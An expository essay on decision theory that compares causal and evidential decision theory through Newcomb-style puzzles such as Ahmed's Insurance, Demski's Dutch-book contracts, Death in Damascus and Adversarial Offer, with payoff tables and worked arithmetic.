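In the version that Spencer calls Ahmed's Insurance, the agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one holding $10. A reliable predictor put $50 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or a $50 debt that the agent must pay if she expected it to take both. Before looking inside, the agent must also bet on whether her prediction was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows all of this from the start.

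| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box, bet she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Take only the opaque box, bet she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

An agent that takes both boxes and bets on the predictor loses $15 whatever she predicted. If the opaque box holds $50, the agent collects $60 from the boxes but loses $75 on the bet. If it holds the debt, the agent loses $40 on the boxes and wins $25 on the bet. Making the opposite choice at both stages guarantees a gain of $25.

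Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever boxes the agent takes. Betting that she predicted correctly is then worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75, or $15, and betting that she didn't is worth −$15. CDT and EDT both give these values, because the agent has already taken the boxes and can treat that choice as evidence of what she predicted.

The agent can foresee its bet when it chooses the boxes. Let q be its probability that the opaque box holds the debt. By CDT's standard, the options are worth:

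- Taking only the opaque box: (1 − q) × $75 − q × $125 = $75 − $200q
- Taking both boxes: −$15

Taking both is better if q is above 45%. At 50%, for example, the agent accepts a certain loss of $15 because it expects to lose $25 otherwise.

Below 45%, it takes only the opaque box and expects to do better. Both choices are ratifiable. An agent sure of taking both boxes thinks there is a 90% chance of the debt, so taking only the opaque box looks worth minus $105. An agent sure of taking only the opaque box thinks the chance is 10%, so that choice looks worth $55. EDT compares that $55 with minus $15 for taking both boxes, and always recommends taking only the opaque box.

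Ahmed's Insurance is therefore a less dependable way for a bookmaker to make money than Adversarial Offer, where a CDT agent buys a box whatever it believes. A bookmaker who offered Ahmed's game to everyone would lose an average of $55 to each customer who took only the opaque box. But she makes exactly $15 from a CDT agent who starts out expecting the debt, even if she hasn't seen the forecast and it is wrong. That agent can't use the two-boxer's excuse that the money was never available, because taking only the opaque box and betting against the predictor would have paid $25 even with the debt already in the box.

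In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces the loss to a change in what the agent counts as relevant. When choosing boxes, a CDT agent ignores what its choice would indicate about the forecast, but it then uses that same evidence to decide how to bet. Ahmed thinks the mistake is to give agents a special perspective on their own acts, from which they may ignore connections that any observer can see.

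### Two selves with the same goal

Spencer excuses the $15 loss by treating the agent's earlier and later selves as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the earlier self thinks the debt is 50% likely. The later self knows which boxes it took and is 90% sure the predictor foresaw that choice. Each cell gives the earlier self's valuation, then the later self's.

| | Later self bets she was right | Later self bets she was wrong |
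|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes only the opaque box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self gets $10 more by taking both boxes, whichever bet the later self makes. The later self does better by betting on the predictor, whichever boxes the earlier self took. So each loses $15, when both could have had $25. Spencer expects many causal decision theorists to agree with him that each self chooses rationally.

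The game has exactly this form only if the earlier self assigns the debt a probability between 45% and 55%. At 60%, the earlier self would rather take only the opaque box if it could rely on the later self to bet against the predictor. It can't, so it takes both boxes and loses the same $15. Spencer's excuse still applies, because neither self can get the $25 alone.

The comparison is still a weaker defence of CDT than it looks. Prisoners in the usual story have different interests, while these two selves share a bank balance and disagree only about how likely the debt is. The earlier self knows that taking both boxes will raise its estimate to 90%, but under CDT it must disregard this when choosing. Someone who already thinks it should disregard this can accept Spencer's excuse, but the excuse gives Ahmed no reason to change his mind.

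The earlier self may also be wrong about what its later self would do. Schwarz raises this possibility in *A dutch book against CDT?* for Psycho Insurance, a similar case of Ahmed's, and the point applies here too. Suppose the agent is confident that it will take both boxes, and therefore that the opaque box holds the debt. It then considers taking only the opaque box. If it would still believe in the debt after doing so, it would bet against the predictor and collect $25 for certain. That is better than losing $15, so taking both boxes would no longer be ratifiable. Spencer's calculation instead assumes that the later self would think the predictor had foreseen its choice, whatever it was. Schwarz finds the alternative defensible but not obviously correct.

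### Could a different sequence have done better?

Ahmed also uses a side bet to attack the reasoning behind two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer knows that taking one box would leave it $1,000 worse off. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the underlying principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle is also a reason to accept a version for sequences, which says that an agent should not make a series of choices if it knows in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave it better off.

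His example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent then makes one of the same two bets as before. (Subtracting $50 from every payoff and putting $10 in the transparent box would turn this into Ahmed's Insurance.)

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
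| One-box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor foresaw its choice, so it will bet that she was right. Under CDT, it one-boxes if it thinks she probably predicted one-boxing, and two-boxes if it thinks she probably didn't. Either way, reversing both the box choice and the bet would have paid exactly $50 more, whatever she predicted. CDT therefore violates the principle for sequences, and Ahmed concludes that the principle for single acts is "completely unmotivated".

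The argument doesn't directly favour EDT, because EDT recommends one-boxing and betting that the predictor was right, which violates the principle for sequences too. But evidentialists don't rely on either principle, while many two-boxers rely on the principle for single acts.

Schwarz answers in a blog post that the principle is attractive because it expresses the idea that an agent should make the most of its present situation, in which it controls only its present act. The better sequence in Newcomb Insurance differs from the agent's own at both stages, so the agent could not reach it by changing only one act. In the original Newcomb's problem, changing one act is enough to gain the $1,000.

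This breaks the parallel that Ahmed needs. The drawback is that CDT then gives different advice depending on whether the agent decides both matters at once or one after the other, even though the agent's desires stay the same and it learns nothing unexpected in between. Schwarz finds this strange, but argues that it follows from taking control seriously.

He had used a similar defence in an earlier case with no predictor. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which an agent and its clone each have a box. A single coin toss determines whether both boxes hold $60 or both are empty. Opening a full box pays $60 and opening an empty one costs $40. The agent also pays $40 if its clone opens an empty box. Whatever the clone does, opening gains the agent an average of $10, so CDT recommends it. But the clone will make the same choice, and if both open,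 the agent loses an average of $10.

Now someone offers the agent a $65 ticket that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. The ticket is worth $70, so both theories recommend buying it. If the agent and its clone both open their boxes, the agent either gains $60 from the box and loses $65 on the ticket, or loses $80 on the box and gains $75 on the ticket. Either way, it loses $5. Schwarz accepts the loss because an agent whose clone opens a box would do worse by leaving its own shut.

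The ticket makes the agent's loss certain but reduces the average loss from $10 to $5. Ahmed's Insurance works the same way. At 90% accuracy, an agent that takes both boxes loses an average of $30 on them and makes $15 on the bet. An observer would have expected a loss even without the bet.

### Settling both stages in advance

Choosing the whole sequence of acts at once might help if the trouble comes from choosing in stages. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) proposes a version of CDT that values present and future acts in the same way, and so satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's Two Rooms.

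Ahmed's Insurance shows that planning doesn't always save money. Suppose the agent thinks the debt has a 50% chance and can bind itself to any sequence of choices. By CDT's usual calculation, the best sequence is to take both boxes and bet against the predictor, which appears to be worth $35. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time about which boxes the agent takes, this sequence loses $45 on average, which is more than the certain loss of $15 that the agent avoided by planning.

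Schwarz gives an example in which a more careful planner also does worse. He adds a fair coin to Newcomb Insurance, which the agent can toss to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees the agent's decisions, including whether to toss the coin, but not how the coin will land. On Schwarz's analysis, an agent that chooses a whole sequence of actions at once will toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, for an average of $75. An agent that chooses one stage at a time, and picks the best ratifiable choice when there are several, will one-box, bet that the predictor was right and get $125.

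For any given contents of the box, the planner's sequence does at least as well. The planner ends up with less because the predictor is less likely to have put $100 in its box. Schwarz compares this predictor, who leaves the better options for agents that can't bind themselves, to the one in the original Newcomb's problem, who leaves them for one-boxers.

### Betting on the difference between the theories

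The insurance cases depend on carefully chosen payoffs, but Demski's side bet can be added to any decision in which CDT and EDT assign different values to an act, provided the agent gives that act a nonzero probability.

Let c be the act's value under CDT, e its value under EDT and p the agent's probability of doing it. Let U be what the agent actually gets from the original decision. If e is higher than c, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays U − c if the agent does the act and nothing otherwise. If this amount is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker. If c is higher than e, the contract pays c − U instead.

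The agent buys the contract shortly before making its decision. It isn't yet choosing the act, so it values the contract as it would any other bet, using the amount it expects to receive given that it does the act. If e is higher, that amount is e − c. The contract pays only if the agent does the act, so its value beforehand is

p × |e − c|

The bookmaker then offers to buy the contract back as part of the decision. Each original act now has two versions, one where the agent sells the contract and one where it keeps it. For the act that the contract concerns, CDT values U at c, so the contract is worth c − c = 0. For any other act, the contract won't pay out, so it is also worth nothing. Under CDT the agent should therefore sell at any price above zero, whichever act it chooses.

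Demski sets the selling price at 2d and the buy-back price at d, so the agent loses d. The agent will buy the contract if 2d is less than p × |e − c|, which limits d to less than half of that amount. A bookmaker who offered only a few cents to buy the contract back could keep nearly all of p × |e − c|.

Newcomb's problem provides an example. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will one-box, and the predictor is 99% accurate.

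- The chance that box B is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%, so CDT values one-boxing at $108,000.
- Given that the agent one-boxes, the chance is 99%, so EDT values one-boxing at $990,000.
- The difference is $882,000, and 10% of this is $88,200.

An agent that holds this contract and one-boxes receives another $892,000 if B is full and pays $108,000 if B is empty. Beforehand the contract is worth $88,200, so the agent will pay $80,000 for it. At the moment of choice, CDT uses a 10.8% probability that B is full, which makes the contract worth 0.108 × $892,000 − 0.892 × $108,000 = $0. The agent therefore sells it back for $40,000, losing $40,000 before anyone opens a box.

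### Why the bets have to be small

Owning a contract this large could change whether the agent one-boxes. Suppose it makes the agent think it has a 20% chance of one-boxing. The chance that B is full rises to 20.6%, and the contract, which still uses the old figure of $108,000, now looks worth $98,000 to an agent that one-boxes. Under CDT, one-boxing and keeping the contract is worth $304,000, while two-boxing and selling it is worth $247,000. So the agent one-boxes, and the bookmaker will probably have to pay the agent $892,000.

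Demski suggests making the contract a thousand times smaller. The agent pays $80 for it and sells it back for $40. It could still gain $892 by one-boxing with the contract, but it would give up $1,000 from the transparent box, so two-boxing remains the better choice under CDT whatever the agent believes about B. The agent is still certain to lose money, though now only $40.

A commenter on Demski's earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, showed why the bets need to be small. In the commenter's example, an agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. The agent is so sure to go left that if it goes right, a cosmic ray has probably struck its circuits, which loses it another 1,000. CDT values the right path at −10 and EDT values it at −1,010. In the earlier version of the argument, the agent bought its bet during the decision and sold it afterwards. A bet costing 1 that paid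 12 for going right without a strike would make the right path worth taking. The agent would then go right on purpose, and its choice would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski replied by reversing the order of the trades and making the bets tiny.

He concedes that this isn't fully convincing, because the laws of probability might apply differently to acts that one controls. But ordinary Dutch books make a similar assumption. People can bet on an election in which they also vote, and nobody constructing a Dutch book asks whether the bet would change the bettor's vote.

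### Where the agent's uncertainty comes from

An agent that knows it follows CDT might be certain that it will two-box, which would make the contract worthless from the start. Demski has tried reversing the scheme for zero-probability acts, by paying the agent to accept a contract and later charging it to cancel. But an agent that won't do the act has no reason to pay to cancel.

The bookmaker's profit also shrinks as the act becomes less likely. If the chance of one-boxing is one in a million, even the full-size contract is worth only about 98 cents. Demski thinks agents with limited computing power must expect to lose a little to clever bookmakers. Such agents might therefore tolerate a large disagreement between the two values for an act they will almost certainly never do.

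He gives several reasons why an agent might remain uncertain. It may not have finished its own calculations, or its designers may force it to try every act occasionally so that it can learn. Alex Mennen, replying to Demski, argues that forced exploration doesn't rescue the scheme. Suppose the agent intends to two-box and sell the small contract for $40, but 10% of the time something forces it to one-box and keep the contract. Nine times in ten it loses $40. The rest of the time it has paid $80 for a contract that yields an average of $882. Its average profit is

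0.9 × (−$40) + 0.1 × $802 = $44.20

The contract gets its value from the forced choices, so buying it was sensible and there is no Dutch book. The bookmaker does no better if the agent can decide in advance what to do with the contract when it is forced to one-box. Mennen points out that CDT's value for one-boxing assumes that the agent intends to one-box, so the agent shouldn't use that value when planning for a case where it one-boxes without intending to.

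The scheme also fails if the agent is uncertain only because it expects more information before it chooses. That information may change the value CDT assigns to the act, so the contract may not be worthless when the agent chooses.

Demski responds that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every agent, including one that sometimes acts at random. CDT advises a one-boxing agent to sell the contract, although one-boxers with the contract make an average of $882. In his view, CDT recommends a Dutch book even if this agent avoids it. This is a fair complaint about CDT's advice, but it is weaker than the original claim because the bookmaker no longer makes a certain profit.

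Mennen's objection has less force against the example in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which adds a bet to Death in Damascus. The man is equally likely to stay or flee because CDT favours neither city, and nothing forces him to act at random. As part of either act, he can pay 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. CDT gives him a 50% chance of surviving in each city, so the bet looks worth half a unit more than it costs. Once he has acted, he is sure that Death predicted it, so he sells the bet for half a unit and is certain to lose the other half. He buys the bet even if he foresees the sale, because the bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not he accepts the first. The bet has the same terms in both cities, so it gives him no reason to change his choice. The example requires Death to foresee where the man will go, even though the man is undecided.

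### Why Demski does not side with EDT

One could object that Demski has only found another case of dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between an agent's plans and its later choices, which critics have already found in both theories. Huttegger and Rothfus note in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (2021) that dynamically inconsistent agents are typically open to Dutch books over time, though some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, deny that this makes them irrational.

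Demski replies that EDT is consistent whenever the payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does. At an earlier time, the agent weighs a later act by its later value multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, so it has no reason to want its later self to choose differently. This argument covers the original Newcomb's problem, but not cases where a predictor responds to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In Huttegger and Rothfus's results, however, whether EDT is consistent depends on how one interprets conditional plans ("if this happens, do that"). On one standard interpretation, EDT agents can reverse their preferences.

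Demski does not conclude that agents should follow EDT. His argument requires CDT to assign the same value as EDT to any act the agent might take. A theory could meet that requirement and still rank acts by what would follow from them, but it would need an account of "what would follow" on which box B would probably be full if the agent one-boxed. Two-boxers reject any such account, so the argument still counts against CDT as they understand it.

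Demski has two reasons for keeping the theories separate. CDT can assign a value to an act that the agent is certain not to do, whereas EDT would have to condition on an event of probability zero. He also thinks that CDT can do better in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge if an agent's decision to cross it rests on unsound reasoning. An agent that relies directly on conditional probabilities can prove that crossing would be disastrous, so it never crosses, although the bridge is safe for an agent that reasons soundly. He thinks an agent can cross if it treats the CDT and EDT values as distinct, even if they are always equal.

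The argument also counts against some of CDT's rivals. Demski applies it to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Suppose a predictor is quite accurate but knows less than the agent about what the agent will choose. EDT then recommends two-boxing, as it does for an agent that has read its own brain scan. Timeless decision theory must either recommend two-boxing too or be open to the same pair of trades, a result Demski calls "unfortunate".

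## How causal decision theorists try to escape

Someone who thinks that two-boxing is right but that buying a box in Adversarial Offer is foolish needs a version of CDT that recommends two-boxing but not buying. An easier reply is that CDT was never meant for such offers, so its performance in them doesn't matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer liken this to complaining that someone has judged a car by driving it underwater. They expect few decision theorists to accept the reply, because the offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

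### Tossing a coin

Adversarial Offer denies the buyer any random device that the seller can't predict. Suppose he has a fair coin and uses it to pick a box. The seller leaves at most one box empty, so whatever she forecast, the toss gives him at least an even chance of the $3:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He now gains at least 50 cents on average, at the seller's expense.

People without a coin can try to behave randomly, but they are bad at it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. By October 2020, after about 2.2 million rounds, its wins reportedly outnumbered its losses by 61%. A seller of boxes could profit from a much smaller advantage.

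CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing the coin. Under CDT, a toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the better of them. A buyer who thinks the seller probably expected him to choose B1 values B1 at −$0.10, B2 at $1.40 and a toss at $0.65, so he buys B2. If the boxes look equally good, CDT permits a toss, but it also permits him to take whichever box comes first in the alphabet, which the seller can foresee. She could also put an extra cent in one box, which might break the tie.

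A seller can also discourage coin tossing by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. The decision to toss is as predictable as any other, even if the result isn't. Under this scheme, a buyer who tosses as predicted pays $1 for nothing. But the scheme is unreliable, because a buyer who suspects that she predicted a toss will think both boxes are empty and keep his dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller watch the buyer and remove the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would now cause the boxes to be empty, which CDT takes into account, so the buyer values a toss at about −$1 and chooses without one. The argument that at least one box must look worth buying then applies as before, and he loses an average of 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that noticing a toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. A causal decision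 theorist may object that the rule unfairly penalizes tossing a coin, but the buyer knows the rule and can still walk away for free.

### The merchant's coin

The coin that Yudkowsky and Soares offered to the man fleeing Death comes from Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014). A merchant will toss a fair coin for the man, for a small fee d, to decide whether he goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus. Death may have foreseen that the man would accept the offer, but can't foresee how the coin lands. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the average payoffs are:

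| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the toss | 5 − d | 5 − d |

Under CDT, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and the man should refuse to pay any fee. Under EDT, he expects to die in whichever city he chooses, so he should pay almost 5 if necessary. Ahmed thinks paying a small fee is obviously right. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends functional decision theory, treats problems of this type as good evidence for choosing between theories, because intuitions about them are more uniform.

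Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, replies that the man does not need to pay for a coin, because he already works like one. If he follows CDT and keeps revising his beliefs as he deliberates, he ends up equally inclined towards both cities, and something other than his reasons has to determine which one he goes to. In William Harper's words, he "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Ahmed's story requires Death to foresee what this device will do but not how the coin will land, and Lu doubts that anything could explain this difference. Records of the man's past would not show what he will do after meeting Death for the first time, and a simulation of his reasoning would show only that he ends up equally inclined towards both cities.

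This is a fair challenge if the man is human. But if the agent is a computer program with a tie-breaking rule in its code, a predictor can simulate the program past the tie to its final choice. A physically random coin would still be unpredictable.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of shots by reading tiny movements of the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of the shot at the last moment but leave a small scar. Using it is clearly sensible, and CDT recommends it, because it makes the goalkeeper's information useless. In the second, the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now leave a scar without helping the kicker, and that people favour the merchant's coin because they are imagining a case like the first, where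 the goalkeeper is still watching.

But if the goalkeeper still saves 99% of shots with his eyes shut, kickers who choose a side score 1% of the time, while kickers who use the gadget score half the time. Anyone who thinks such success rates matter in Death in Damascus will think they matter here too.

Lu accepts that CDT agents will do badly if the story makes sense, but blames their circumstances. That defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers usually find less money in the boxes. In this story, one city is always safe, and the merchant will sell a coin toss to anyone.

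*Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, distinguishes four versions of the story by what Death can foresee. The table gives each agent's average result, assuming a CDT agent stays undecided between the cities until something leads it to choose one.

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
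| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT agents do better in the first two versions, and only the third is a problem for them. The post gives reasons to doubt that CDT recommends staying undecided even there. An undecided man who knows that Death has foreseen the outcome is sure he will die, so going straight to either city or tossing the coin looks better to him. If he settles on the coin, going straight to a city looks better by the amount of the fee. Since neither indecision nor any choice is stable, the post suggests that CDT may have no advice for such cases, or may need an extra rule. If that rule is to choose the state of mind in which he can expect to do best, he should pay for the toss, as Ahmed says.

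Solomon argues that, ignoring the fee, the undecided man should be indifferent between choosing either city and tossing a coin. When the man gives himself a 50% chance of dying in Aleppo, he is unsure whether he would certainly die there or certainly survive. Tossing the coin would replace this with a true 50% chance of death, which is better if Death is in Aleppo and worse if he isn't. The man thinks these are equally likely, so he has nothing to gain by tossing. But the argument leaves out the evidence his choice would give him, since Death is almost certainly in Aleppo if he goes there.

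### Allowing only ratifiable choices

A coin would be more useful to a causal decision theorist whose theory required it. Some versions of CDT allow only ratifiable choices, which are those that still look best once the agent is sure of making them. In Adversarial Offer without a coin, all three options fail this test:

| The buyer is sure he will | Value of that option | Something that looks better |
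|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | B2, worth at least $1.25 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | B1, worth at least $1.25 |
| Decline | $0 | Either box, worth at least $1.25 |

If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, tossing it is ratifiable. When he is sure he will toss it, he has no reason to think one box is more likely to be full than the other, so neither looks better than the toss. Under this version of CDT, he should therefore toss the coin, even if one box contains an extra cent, though he may then need slightly uneven odds. He makes a profit, while an EDT agent without a coin would have declined to buy.

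But if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin would rather decline, so once again no option is ratifiable. He could avoid this only by hiding that he is using a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that a causal decision theorist who insists that buyers can always do this might as well say that predictors are impossible or irrelevant.

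### Deliberating until nothing changes

Other causal decision theorists look for stability in the agent's state of mind instead of in a particular act. The idea comes from Brian Skyrms, who modelled deliberation as a loop in which the agent keeps revising its leanings and its beliefs about the world in light of each other. Solomon applies the same loop to The Frustrater. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Joyce argues that a choice is fully rational only if the agent has first used all the information it can get in this way.

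Ahmed's Psycho Insurance shows how much can depend on where the loop starts. An agent may press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs $1 if a highly reliable predictor expected it to press, and pays $1 if she didn't. Leaving the button alone pays nothing. The agent can then bet that she was right, which wins 50 cents if she was and loses $1.50 if she wasn't. It expects to take the bet, so its total payoffs are:

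| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected no pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press and bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

An agent who presses the button and bets on the predictor loses 50 cents for certain, even if her forecast was wrong. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book against CDT.

Let x be the agent's probability that it will press. Since it trusts the predictor, x is also roughly its probability that she expected it to press. By CDT's standard, pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing is worth

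(1 − x) × $0.50 − x × $1.50 = $0.50 − $2x

Suppose x starts at 70%. Not pressing is then worth −$0.90, so pressing looks better and x rises. At 90%, not pressing is worth −$1.30, so pressing looks better still, and x keeps rising until the agent is certain to press. If x starts at 30%, not pressing is worth −$0.10, which is better than pressing, and x falls to zero. At exactly 50%, the two acts look equally good and x doesn't change, but any small shift away from 50% would grow.

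So there are three states in which deliberation can stop. In the table, the predictor can foresee what an undecided agent eventually does.

| State of mind | What the agent can expect | How the acts it hasn't settled on look |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to press | −$0.50 | Not pressing: −$1.50 |
| Undecided, at 50% | $0 | Pressing or not pressing: −$0.50 each |
| Decided not to press | +$0.50 | Pressing: −$0.50 |

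The undecided agent expects $0 because it is equally likely to press and lose 50 cents or not press and gain 50 cents, assuming the predictor is right in both cases. CDT values each act separately at less than $0 because it ignores the link between the act and the forecast.

Schwarz distinguishes two versions of CDT. On the "permissive" version, an agent may make any choice that is stable in this sense. On the "best-equilibrium" version, which he prefers, it may make only the best of the stable choices, judged by what it can expect if it makes them. Permissive CDT appears to allow the agent to press the button and lose 50 cents. Best-equilibrium CDT, like EDT, recommends not pressing and taking the bet, for a gain of 50 cents. The best-equilibrium rule would also select taking only the opaque box in Ahmed's Insurance. Taking both boxes is ratifiable there too, but the agent can expect to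 lose $15 by taking both and to gain $55 by taking only the opaque one.

Ahmed's case against CDT relies on an agent that thinks the predictor probably expected it to press. Schwarz asks whether the agent thinks this before or after it deliberates. If it starts out 70% confident of this, it shouldn't stay that confident. Once it concludes that not pressing is right, it will be confident that it won't press, and therefore that the predictor didn't expect it to. A best-equilibrium agent never finishes deliberating with a high probability of pressing, so it never accepts the certain loss.

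This deals with Psycho Insurance, but it creates a difficulty for CDT. An agent that starts at 70% and follows the step-by-step procedure moves towards pressing, so Schwarz's agent has to decide in another way. It compares what it can expect given each stable choice, which is how EDT ranks acts. Best-equilibrium CDT still recommends two-boxing, because one-boxing isn't stable and so isn't part of the comparison. But a two-boxer who thinks it's a mistake to choose an act for the good news it brings may wonder why doing so becomes acceptable when several acts are stable.

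If the predictor can't foresee what an undecided agent will end up doing, the result in Psycho Insurance is much the same. The undecided agent thinks the predictor has only an even chance of being right, so it refuses the bet and again expects $0. Deciding not to press is still the best stable choice.

In Adversarial Offer, by contrast, the outcome depends on whether the seller can predict what an undecided buyer will end up doing. If she can't, remaining undecided is stable and worth 50 cents, so the buyer does better than an EDT agent, who declines, as Schwarz points out. If she can predict it with her usual accuracy, remaining undecided is worth −25 cents, although buying either box directly still looks worth 50 cents. Nothing is then stable, so there is no equilibrium for the best-equilibrium rule to select.

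Causal decision theorists also disagree about what an agent should do when deliberation leaves it undecided. According to Lu, Harper thinks the agent must choose at random, using the probabilities it reached in deliberation, while Joyce lets it pick any act that still has some probability, using any tie-breaker it likes. Joyce's view therefore permits a buyer to always take the box on the left, even though a seller who knows this habit can leave that box empty every time. Harper's view protects the buyer only if the buyer's internal chance device is as hard to predict as a coin toss.

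Huttegger argues that deliberation can often bring EDT and CDT into agreement, because by the end the agent's act may provide no evidence that the agent hasn't already taken into account. The theories still conflict when the agent doesn't expect to be fully effective, which seems to be true of a buyer whose choice depends on a tie-breaker outside his control. The seller knows how the tie will break, and the buyer can't learn this by deliberating longer.

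### Judging options by their worst case

A buyer who doesn't know which forecast the seller made could refuse to settle on a single probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a version of CDT in which he considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. Suppose he considers two distributions, one with a 75% chance that the seller expected him to buy B1 and the other with a 75% chance that she expected B2. At worst, each box has a 25% chance of being full, so buying it is worth −25 cents. Declining is worth nothing under either distribution, so he declines.

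This agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every distribution, so its worst case is also $1,000 better. Because he expects to decline the seller's boxes on Tuesday, he has no reason to pay her 20 cents on Monday.

The rule also gives the buyer a reason to toss a coin, which ordinary CDT does not. Tossing an unpredictable coin is worth at least 50 cents under both distributions, while each box alone may be worth −25 cents. The man in Ahmed's story would pay the merchant for the same reason, if he took seriously both the possibility that Death is probably in Aleppo and the possibility that Death is probably in Damascus. If the seller punishes coin-tossing, the buyer can decline.

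One objection is that the two boxes are roughly complementary bets, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of a pair of complementary bets. Agents that maximise expected utility with a single probability distribution do so, and the seller exploits this. Seamus Bradley argues that agents with several distributions should not follow this principle, and that not following it helps them avoid some Dutch books.

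A bigger problem is that the protection depends on which distributions the buyer considers. If they all put each box's chance of being full between 45% and 55%, the worst case for buying a box is an expected gain of 35 cents, so he buys. A seller who is right 75% of the time can offer any prize below $4 and still profit on average. To be safe from all such offers, the buyer must consider, for each box, a chance of 25% or less that it is full. EDT uses the 25% figure because it is the chance that a box is full given that he buys it. The worst-case rule can therefore protect him without recommending one-boxing, but only if he includes EDT's figure among the possibilities he considers.

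### Disliking risk

Unlike the worst-case agent, Solomon's cautious agent has a single probability distribution, but it gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. It can take the envelope in The Frustrater if it has suitable beliefs. Solomon also works out where its beliefs settle if it deliberates in Skyrms's way. Suppose the agent squares its probabilities to get the weights, and the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, with his errors split evenly. The agent ends up about 85% confident that it will take the envelope and 7% confident that it will take each box, and all three options look equally good to it. If it then acts with those probabilities, it usually takes the envelope and gets the safe $40.

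Deliberation helps the same sort of agent less in Adversarial Offer. The more confident he is of declining, the more likely he thinks it is that both boxes are full. With squared weights, a box is worth its price to him when the chance that it is full is about 58%. If the seller is right 75% of the time and her errors are evenly split, all three options look equally good to him when he is 48% confident of buying B1, 48% of buying B2 and 5% of declining (rounded). If he acts with these probabilities, he buys a box about 95% of the time. If the seller predicts which box he buys as accurately as before, he still loses 25 cents per purchase on average.

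Solomon thinks risk aversion explains some other intuitions against CDT. In Egan's Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He wants them gone, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose he starts out 95% sure that he isn't one, and values success at 100 and his own death at −1,000. Pressing is worth 45 by CDT's usual calculation but −7.25 with squared weights, so a cautious Paul doesn't press the button.

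Caution makes no difference in Ahmed's story about the merchant, because the cities and the coin carry the same risk of death. Solomon counts this in favour of his account, since an explanation that fitted every case would be suspicious. But because his account doesn't explain this case, a causal decision theorist who accepts it still needs another answer to Ahmed.

### Choosing a policy

The certain loss in Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out arises because the buyer expects on Monday that he will make a losing purchase on Tuesday, and pays to prevent it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a theory they call policy-CDT, which tells him to follow on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He has four options: pay to opt out, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Whatever the seller forecast, refusing everything leaves him 20 cents better off than opting out, so he won't pay the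 fee.

He still buys a box, because the seller made her forecast on Sunday and at least one box looks worth 50 cents more than its price. Policy-CDT saves him from a certain loss of 20 cents, but he now loses 25 cents on average. It makes no difference in the original Adversarial Offer, where there is only one decision to make.

It is also unclear when the policy should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent must follow the policy it would have chosen before its first decision, it should one-box, because a commitment made on Thursday would have influenced Friday's scan. If nobody had offered it a peppermint, its first decision would have come after the scan, so it should have two-boxed. Few causal decision theorists would want the right choice in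 Newcomb's problem to depend on whether the agent had been offered a peppermint.
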